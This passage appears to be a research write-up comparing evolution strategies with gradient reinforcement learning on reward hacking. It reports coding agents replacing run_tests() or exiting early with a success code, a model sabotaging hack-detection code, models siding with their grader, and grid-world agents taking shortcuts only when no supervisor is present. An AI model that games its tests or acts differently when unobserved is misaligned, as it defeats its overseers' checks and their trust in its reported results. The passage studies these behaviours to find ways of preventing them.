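The formula was checked on three Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, by testing 200 pairs on school mathematics questions for each model and batch size. Between 12.5% and 49.5% of pairs tied, and the formula was off by two percentage points on average. Ties were most common for the largest model with four questions per batch. Even then, five pairs were enough for a 95% chance that at least one pair didn't tie, since $0.495^5 \approx 0.03$. With 16 or 32 questions, two pairs were enough.

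Yet training with two pairs still collapsed when Cho and Han used z-scores, mostly because of the standardisation. With only two numbers, z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a lead of one question in 16 produces as large an update as a lead of ten. When Cho and Han used the raw differences instead, none of the three models collapsed on either task, mathematics or classifying questions. Accuracy improved in five of the six cases and held steady in the other, where the smallest model was probably too weak at mathematics to learn from the reward.

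Ba and colleagues, whose main runs used 32 perturbations, found that using z-scores raised training rewards. The two results are compatible because 32 scores give a far better estimate of the spread than two do. Ba and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer perturbations. After 300 updates, cutting the number of perturbations from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with three billion.

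Standardisation caps the influence of an exploit worth a million points, but it can magnify one that fools the checker on a single question if the honest copies tie. Cho and Han suggest a minimum value for the standard deviation, so that tiny differences produce small updates, but they didn't test it. Developers could also avoid ties by replacing the binary check with a finer score, such as another model's rating, though that may introduce new exploits.

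### Selecting for novelty or for several goals

Evolution doesn't have to select for the score at all. Novelty search selects networks whose behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. The developer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. The novelty of a network $x$ is then its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, in the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

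$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Lehman and Stanley (2011) found in *Abandoning Objectives* that selecting for novelty beat selecting for the objective on maze navigation and two-legged walking. The objective in the mazes rewards a robot for a short straight-line distance to the exit, which leads it into dead ends. In a version built by Such and colleagues, a network with more than four million weights sees the maze from above as an image. Their ordinary GA got stuck in a dead end, ES did worse, and two gradient-trained methods, DQN and A2C, also failed. The same GA reached the exit when it selected for novelty.

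Novelty search's success depends on the maze. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a medium maze in 49 of 50 runs and a hard one in 48, but solved two harder mazes in only 39 and 24.

In these mazes, the straight-line reward is a flawed proxy along the way, but it is highest at the exit, where the designers want the robot to go. Novelty search helps the robot get past behaviour that scores well early but leads to a dead end. When an exploit has the highest score instead, novelty search favours the first network to perform it, because the behaviour is new. Later copies lose that advantage as similar behaviour fills the archive, so the exploit doesn't take over the population as it would in an elitist GA.

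Legitimate solutions lose their advantage in the same way. In Segal and Sipper's *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022), novelty search found the way out of a maze but then struggled to find a faster route, because reaching the exit was no longer new.

Novelty search can also favour behaviour that nobody wants. In *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, Jackson and Daley (2019) selected Atari-playing networks for unusual sequences of button presses. These networks scored lower than those from an ordinary GA but played in distinct styles, such as using obstacles more or staying alive longer. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search explores unproductively in domains that place no limits on behaviour. A robot that left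 the map through a simulator bug would be rated extremely novel.

Runs that don't use the flawed score to select parents still tend to use it to choose which network to keep. Jackson and Daley selected parents for novelty but used the game score to choose each generation's elite, so an exploit that novelty search found by accident could be chosen as elite.

Quality-diversity methods select for both high scores and varied behaviour. They divide possible behaviours into cells, and each network competes for a high score only within its own cell. If an exploit requires one kind of behaviour, it can win that cell while networks that do the task as intended survive in the others. If it works with many kinds of behaviour, each cell may end up with its own version. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes an example of the second case, in which one quality-diversity run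 evolved a varied set of images that all reliably fooled an image classifier. Lehman suggests using this ability for testing, by evolving many situations that reveal hidden faults in a trained system. Developers could likewise search for exploits in a reward before training a network on it.

Segal and Sipper's method selects some parents for score and others for novelty, and adjusts the balance during the run. In their mazes, 75% of parents were initially selected for novelty. That share rose by ten percentage points whenever the best score failed to improve and fell by ten whenever it improved. This helps a search that is stuck. But if an exploit kept raising the best score, the share would fall to zero in eight generations, just when the population needed alternatives to the exploit. One of Jackson and Daley's methods has a similar weakness, because it brings back unusual networks from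 its archive only when scores stop rising.

Another option is to keep several fitness measures separate instead of adding them up. Under *Pareto selection*, a network survives unless another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This protects against an exploit only if the exploit fails one of the measures. For example, a robot arm stacking Lego blocks might have separate scores for the height of the red block's bottom face and for contact between the two blocks. Flipping the block scores 1 for height and 0 for contact, while proper stacking scores 1 for both, so stacking eliminates flipping. A half-trained arm that averages 0.5 on each measure doesn't eliminate flipping, but it survives alongside it. If height were the only score, selection would favour flipping over the half-trained arm.

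### Varying the tests and re-testing the winner

Many exploits depend on some detail of the test that never changes. The networks that ate every other object, for instance, succeeded only because food and poison always alternated. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes a general method for varying such details when evolving robot controllers in simulation. The designer separates simulator features that match the real world from those that are artifacts of the program. The simulator then varies the artificial features at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on them can't score well consistently. It also varies the realistic features a little, to allow for errors in the model.

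Jakobi evolved controllers that used vision to steer a robot towards a triangle and away from a square. Those that did reliably well in simulation were also extremely robust on the real robot, even in very noisy conditions. Other roboticists have objected that the approach gives no general rule for what to vary or by how much, so each new task can take a lot of trial and error. Designers also have to suspect a feature before they can vary it. The aircraft-braking software exploited a numerical overflow in the simulator, and varying the planes' weight or speed might not have stopped it.

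Varied tests work best with a score that requires consistency, such as the median. The Q\*bert network triggered its bug in only eight of 30 games, but those eight gave it a very high average. The re-test that Such and colleagues use to filter out lucky elites also takes an average, so it would have chosen this network too. The median would have been low, because the network scored poorly in the other 22 games. However, the median would not filter out an exploit that works more than half the time.

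Some researchers re-test the leading networks in conditions that weren't used to select the parents. Jackson and Daley chose their elite on separate validation games, which favours networks that cope with new conditions. Lehman notes that researchers in evolutionary robotics often test networks in the same conditions they used for training, and recommends adding unseen environments to the field's benchmarks.

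Segal and Sipper ran each generation's elite through 100 validation games that didn't influence the search, but reported the best validation score from any generation, which favours lucky results. Such and colleagues first picked the elite with the best score, then reported its average over 200 new games. New games can expose luck or a reliance on particular starting conditions, but if they use the same flawed scoring rule, a reliable exploit will score just as well in them. Detecting the exploit requires a different measure of success, and if developers keep selecting on that measure, it becomes part of the proxy.

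### Changing the evaluator

Developers usually deal with exploits by rewriting the fitness function. Lehman describes the usual cycle, in which a sensible score produces absurd behaviour, the experimenter patches the score, and the patch may lead to another exploit. Researchers often don't report these failures because they happen before the final experiment, and Lehman thinks the field underrates the problem as a result. The cycle only wastes time in a simulator, but an early version of the score could cause real harm on a robot that works among people.

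One remedy Lehman proposes is to let people choose which networks reproduce. A person who sees a cleaning robot make a mess in order to clean it up can reject it. But people tire of judging thousands of candidates, so researchers train a model to predict their choices. Those predictions are a proxy that can be exploited, like the reward models used to train language models. Having people occasionally check the candidates where the model is least reliable would make the proxy harder to exploit without requiring them to judge every network. Lehman also suggests that demonstrations of acceptable behaviour could replace part of the score.

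The evaluator can evolve along with the solutions. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes a method that evolves one population of solutions and another of objective functions that score them. Each objective function combines several goals into one number in its own way, so an exploit that depends on one combination could lose its advantage under the others. However, SAFE selects objective functions for being different from one another, as Segal and Sipper explain, and being different doesn't make them closer to what the designers want. A flaw shared by all the goals would also be present in every combination.

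ES could also use a KL penalty, which lowers each copy's score by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original model. Suppose an exploiter scores 1 by always answering with a symbol that the original model would give once in 10,000 answers. Its KL divergence is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. An honest copy scores 0.9 with a divergence of 1, so its penalised score is higher than the exploiter's only if $\beta$ is above about 0.012.

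Qiu and colleagues didn't add such a penalty to ES, so the evidence comes from gradient RL, and it is mixed. In their conciseness experiment, a modest penalty stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found no benefit.

In that 2026 paper, researchers trained a Llama model with eight billion weights to get high scores from a judge model, using either no penalty or one of four values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured with a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. One possible reason is that flattery in fairly ordinary sentences may raise a weak judge's scores while adding little KL, whereas nonsense symbols are very unlike the original model's answers.

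In ES, the penalty would also leave much of the drift in the weights unchanged, because it acts only on changes that affect the model's outputs on the prompts where developers measure it. To protect other skills, developers would have to include prompts from outside the training task.

### Which remedies does gradient RL share?

Varied simulators, unseen test conditions, human judgement and KL penalties all change how a network is scored, so developers can use them with gradient RL too. They can also save versions of a gradient-trained network during training and re-test them, just as a GA re-tests its leading candidates. With either method, they can patch a reward or add a second measure without changing the training algorithm.

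GRPO also standardises its rewards, so it has the same limit on how much an outlier can count. Replacing the rewards with ranks would lower that limit in GRPO too.

Gradient-based RL can also reward novelty. Such and colleagues point out that they tested DQN and A2C with only their default exploration methods, and that better ones might let them solve the maze too. Jackson and Daley mention gradient-trained agents that earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Quality diversity and Pareto selection need a population, but gradient RL could train its members, though this would take more compute.

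Evolution has an advantage when the safest score depends on many trials together. A GA or ES can use a network's median or worst result over 30 games as its fitness without any other change, whereas standard gradient RL raises the average reward of individual runs and needs a modified update to target a median or minimum. Gradient training has the advantage when feedback is hard to obtain and arrives step by step. Lehman notes that a gradient-trained agent can learn when to request a hard-to-obtain judgement during a task. This is harder to transfer to evolution because evolution usually scores a whole run at once.

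## Would evolution prevent the reward hacking seen in language-model agents?

Evolution probably wouldn't prevent reward hacking if the starting model already cheats occasionally and cheating scores higher than honest work, because any method that favours higher scores can make cheating more common. An evolution strategy might take longer to reinforce cheating, because it scores each perturbed model on its total reward over many tasks, and one lucky cheat adds little. These are predictions, since no one appears to have published a test of an evolution strategy in a coding environment that a model can hack. An open testbed suitable for this experiment already exists.

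### How coding agents cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with gradient RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One hack was to end the program early with an exit code that signals success, so that no test could fail.

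The model learned to hack, and its behaviour also got worse on tasks unrelated to the training. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The bad behaviour on unrelated tasks largely disappeared when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, though the model still learned to hack.

In a smaller, open-source environment, a model found a hack with no such preparation. The environment uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). A solution can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. The prompt includes the function's name but doesn't describe the loophole.

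Before training, Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with GRPO, it learned to hack in every run, usually within 80 to 100 updates. On separate problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, meaning their code passed their own version of the tests but failed the real ones. In another 14% of cases, the code was correct, but the model replaced the tests anyway. Training without the loophole left the hacking rate at about zero.

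Wang and colleagues classify exploits by what they attack. The simplest exploits amplify surface features that a reward happens to favour, such as length or flattery. At the other end of their scale, a model alters the environment that produces the score, for example by rewriting tests or tampering with logs. The nonsense symbols in the conciseness experiment are close to the first kind, and replacing run_tests() is an example of the last kind.

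The difference matters for the smoothing argument because replacing a test function is ordinary programming, which a pretrained model has seen a great deal of, and there are many ways to do it. The trained Qwen models wrote functions that returned immediately, checked only a few memorised answers, or printed the test values without comparing them to anything. They also hacked when the function had a different name from the one used in training. A small change to the weights could alter the wording of such a hack and leave it working.

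An honest solution to a hard problem may well be more fragile than a reward hack, since one wrong token can make it fail. Nobody appears to have measured how well either tolerates noise in a coding agent's weights.

### Which steps depended on gradients?

These models learned to program through backpropagation, which in some of Anthropic's runs included training on documents that described specific hacks. If an ES run started from the same model, the model would already have that knowledge.

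The model discovered the LeetCode hack through sampling. Each GRPO update used 256 answers, so at a rate of 0.09%, an attempt would appear about once every four updates. Over 80 updates, the model would produce about 18 attempts even if the rate never rose. An ES round with 30 copies and 16 problems produces 480 answers, which would contain an attempt about every two rounds if the perturbed copies attempted the hack at the same rate, though the rate might be lower under greedy decoding.

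Gradient RL then had to make the hack more common, and the two methods would probably differ at this step. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question, so luck on other problems doesn't affect the hack's advantage. If 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one hack passes, the hack gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

ES compares the copies' total scores. Suppose each of 30 copies tries 16 problems and solves each with a 20% chance, independently of the others. The average total is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. Hacking one problem adds a single point, or about 0.6 standard deviations, so chance differences between copies would often hide its effect. But if a perturbation makes one copy hack all 16 problems, that copy scores 16 and its standardised score is about 4.4, close to the maximum of 5.4 for a population of 30. ES should therefore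 reinforce a general tendency to hack more quickly than scattered hacks.

Backpropagation may matter most for the sabotage Anthropic saw, because the sabotage depends on what else changes in the model when it learns to hack. ES changes far more weights than backpropagation does, mostly at random. This might weaken the link between hacking and other misbehaviour, or it might separately damage the model's safety training.

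### Models that side with the grader

A model can also learn to care about the grader, the program or model that scores its work. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that considers faking its test results, but solves the task honestly because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking. A simple game-playing agent that collects points in an unintended way is reward hacking, but it can't be reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

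Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then get a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more each copy's behaviour follows the grader's preference in its documents, the more the model seeks reward.

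They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty accounted for most of the difference. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

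Training a model to hack had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version trained to exploit its rewards.

The pattern may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), reports that the test showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

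Højmark and colleagues compared stages of gradient RL but did not include an evolved model, so their results can't separate the effect of backpropagation from the effect of rewarding whatever the grader scores highly. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets high scores, so ES would favour it too.

### Can a trait spread without gradients?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking also becomes dominant if training is varied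 enough, even if it starts out very rare.

Apollo Research tested its framework on reinforcement learning, so the results aren't direct evidence about evolution. But the idea that traits spread when they occur alongside high reward doesn't depend on gradients. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for this spread using only a model's output probabilities before and after an update.

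Let $s$ measure a trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer is a hack and 0 if it isn't. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on average. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. The equation's second term covers traits whose value can change for the same answer, such as a pattern of activity inside the network. That term is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself.

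Suppose a model hacks in 1% of its answers, every hack passes, and 30% of honest answers pass. If an update makes each answer's new probability proportional to its reward, passing answers become about 3.26 times as likely and failing answers disappear, so the hacking rate rises to 3.26%. If the pass rates stay the same, it reaches 10% after two updates, 27% after three and 55% after four. This calculation uses no gradient and requires only that the model hacks sometimes to begin with, that hacks pass more often than honest answers, and that the update favours answers that pass.

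Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, which they trained with GRPO to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly, but its tendency to follow wrong hints still changed during training, and the equation's estimates closely tracked the change.

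They call this *trait hitchhiking*, because a trait that the reward doesn't target can spread alongside rewarded behaviour. Something similar seems to have happened in the LeetCode environment. In some runs, the researchers correctly identified every hack and left it out of the GRPO update, but the hacking rate still rose to 0.9%. Correct answers that also replaced the tests continued to earn reward, so test replacement could spread with them. Subtracting reward for each hack kept the rate at about zero.

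For ES, a similar equation follows from the update rule. Let $h_i$ be the hacking rate of perturbed copy $i$ and $Z_i$ its standardised score. If hacking changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights, the centre's hacking rate changes by

$$\Delta h \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\,\text{Cov}(Z, h)$$

With Qiu and colleagues' step size of half σ, the centre's hacking rate rises each round by half the correlation between score and hacking, multiplied by the standard deviation of the copies' hacking rates. If that standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points and the correlation is 0.4, the centre's rate rises by 0.1 points in a round. The rise is slow at first, but the copies' rates will usually vary more as hacking becomes more common.

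A large noise scale could make the approximation inaccurate. If smoothing made hacking copies score worse than the others, hacking would correlate negatively with the score and decline. The correlation also varies by chance. With 30 copies, an irrelevant trait will typically show a correlation of about 0.19 with the score, in either direction, so traits can drift without selection.

### Would weight noise prevent early lock-in?

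In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), gradient RL seems to fail because the model settles on an exploit before it tries anything better. The experiments use small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers designed to test AI safety. A language model receives the grid as text and picks a move at each step. Training raises an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well the model does what the designers wanted.

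Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights using GRPO. In the boat race that Huang and colleagues also used, models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow tile instead of going round the track. The models with 7 and 14 billion weights reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. An agent that completes laps can reach a hidden score of about 50. Before training, the models scored badly on both measures, with no such gap between them.

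Their explanation is that the model is already competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately. GRPO reinforces that strategy because it scores higher than the less consistent attempts in its group, and the model never samples a complete lap. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term *rich-get-richer dynamics* for this sort of dependence on the first strategies a model explores.

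Several remedies failed in one or more of the grid worlds. Comparing individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit without preventing it, and showing the model ten past steps instead of two didn't help. A small bonus for choosing tokens more randomly had no useful effect, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. The runs used groups of only four attempts, so larger groups might have found more alternatives.

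Weight noise does explore differently. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of moving on round the track at each step and otherwise turns back. It would move on eight times in a row in about four of every 100 billion attempts. A perturbed copy whose weights favor moving on would do so at every step, because those weights stay the same for the whole episode. Çağatan and Zhao say the models needed to keep to a different route in this way.

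But finding the lap wouldn't be enough, because the observed reward hardly favours it over the exploit of stepping on and off one arrow tile. Each arrow tile earns 3 points and each step loses 1, so a lap of eight steps and four arrows earns 4 points. Eight steps of the exploit also earn 4. In the experiments, a much larger Qwen model that completed laps without any training earned an observed reward of 24, compared with 22 for the exploit. Even if ES found laps more often than GRPO, the reward would do little to favour them. With scores this close, ES would tend to favour whichever behaviour tolerates noise better, and that could be the simpler back-and-forth movement.

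Better exploration could even increase reward hacking in the Absent Supervisor world. A shortcut there crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden score always includes a penalty for crossing it, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The best policy under the observed reward is therefore to take the safe route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut at other times. The model with 14 billion weights reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The gap of about 15 would be expected if the penalty is 30 and the model took the shortcut in the half of episodes without a supervisor.

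ES is more likely to help on Island Navigation, where the reward matches the designers' aim. The smaller models misidentified water as the goal and learned to walk into it, because dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering. Reaching the real goal scores much higher, so if ES found it, the reward would favor continuing to reach it. One run with the largest model found the goal.

### Scale and cost

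The agents that hack in these studies are often much larger than any model that Qiu and colleagues trained with ES. Their largest model had eight billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes later work on mathematics, Sudoku and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. A related project trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights to judge their own confidence better. None of these tasks requires a model to use tools over many steps, as a coding agent does. The post lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES but describes no new test of it.

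Larger populations are harder to run efficiently because every perturbed copy has its own weights, so a graphics processor can't easily run many copies together. In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, which gets round this by restricting how each copy may differ from the centre. It perturbs each matrix of weights by the product of two thin random matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but the simplest perturbation of this kind needs only 8,192 random numbers. The processor can do the main calculation once for the whole batch and add a small correction for each copy. Because the update averages over many copies, it can still change the matrix in many independent directions. Sarkar and colleagues report up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

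ES needs less arithmetic per token than gradient RL. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. Training on it by backpropagation takes roughly six more, and a KL penalty adds another two for the reference model. ES only generates tokens, so it could process four or five times as many with the same arithmetic. It also doesn't store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs, which take up a lot of memory when an agent's transcript is long.

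For long agent tasks, though, running the episodes may use more resources than the training. If each episode takes half an hour of running code and waiting for tools, a GRPO update with 256 episodes uses 128 hours of environment time, and an ES round with 30 copies each running 16 tasks uses 240. Running the episodes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total. ES would use fewer resources overall only if it needed fewer rounds or if the saving on arithmetic outweighed the extra episodes. Its gradient estimate doesn't get noisier as the number of actions grows, which could reduce the number of rounds, but no published agent experiment appears to have measured this.

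### A matched comparison

A fair test needs an environment where gradient RL reliably hacks the reward, since otherwise finding no hacking under ES proves very little. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* shows how easily an experiment can fail this requirement. It describes seven attempts to make a half-billion-parameter model exploit a flawed reward in Wordle using GRPO. None of the runs produced a model that kept hacking, even though one had no KL penalty, and several made the model better at the game.

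One reason was that exploiting the reward in the early versions scored only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. The author later raised the advantage to about 1.2 points, and some exploitation appeared during training but disappeared by the end. If these had been ES runs, they might have looked like evidence that evolution resists hacking.

The LeetCode environment avoids this problem. GRPO hacked in every run, the starting model almost never does, and the real tests give a separate measure of success. A comparison could work like this:

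1. Both methods start from Qwen3-4B and use the same problems and reward. They also train the same weights. The existing GRPO runs trained only small matrices added to the model, so ES should either perturb those matrices or face a GRPO run that trains the whole model.
2. Each method trains once with the loophole and once without it. The runs without it show how high an honest model can score.
3. The researchers regularly test each model on separate problems and record its proxy score, its success on the real tests and its hacking rate. They use the same decoding for both methods.
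4. ES runs at several noise scales, for example from 0.0005 to 0.002, with both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling.
5. GRPO runs at several strengths of KL penalty, including zero. ES should also have a version with a penalty, so that the comparison doesn't confuse the optimiser with the objective.

The main result would be the hacking rate at equal proxy scores, within the range that models can reach without hacking. Each setting also needs several random seeds. If ES hacked in none of three runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of hacked runs would still be 63%. With five clean runs the limit is 45%, and with ten it is 26%. The researchers should choose the best setting on one set of seeds and test it on another. In the Wordle experiment, one apparent case of hacking had to be withdrawn because the result didn't hold up when repeated.

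A second set of runs could separate the effect of finding a hack from the effect of reinforcing it. The researchers would first train versions of Qwen3-4B that hack in about 1% and 10% of their answers, then continue training them with each method. If ES didn't lead to hacking from a starting rate of 0.09% but did from 10%, its advantage would be that it finds the exploit later. If hacking declined under ES even from 10%, that would be much stronger evidence that smoothing works against hacking.

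The researchers could use the covariance equation to forecast these runs with little compute. Before training, they could perturb the 10% model a few hundred times and check whether the copies that hack more also score higher. At the original rate of 0.09%, they would need far more answers, because 30,000 answers would contain only about 27 hacking attempts.

These experiments don't need a large laboratory. A GRPO run of 200 updates took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, so testing five penalty strengths with five seeds each would take about 75 hours on the same machine. ES would generate nearly twice as many answers per run as GRPO (96,000 against 51,200) but would skip backpropagation. If ES runs also took three hours, testing every combination of four noise scales and two kinds of decoding with five seeds each would take 120 hours. Repeating the GRPO and ES runs without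 the loophole would roughly double the total, to a little over two weeks.

Researchers could then give the finished models Højmark and colleagues' test. An ES model might leave run_tests() alone because it predicts that someone would catch the change, and researchers could not tell that from the hacking rate.
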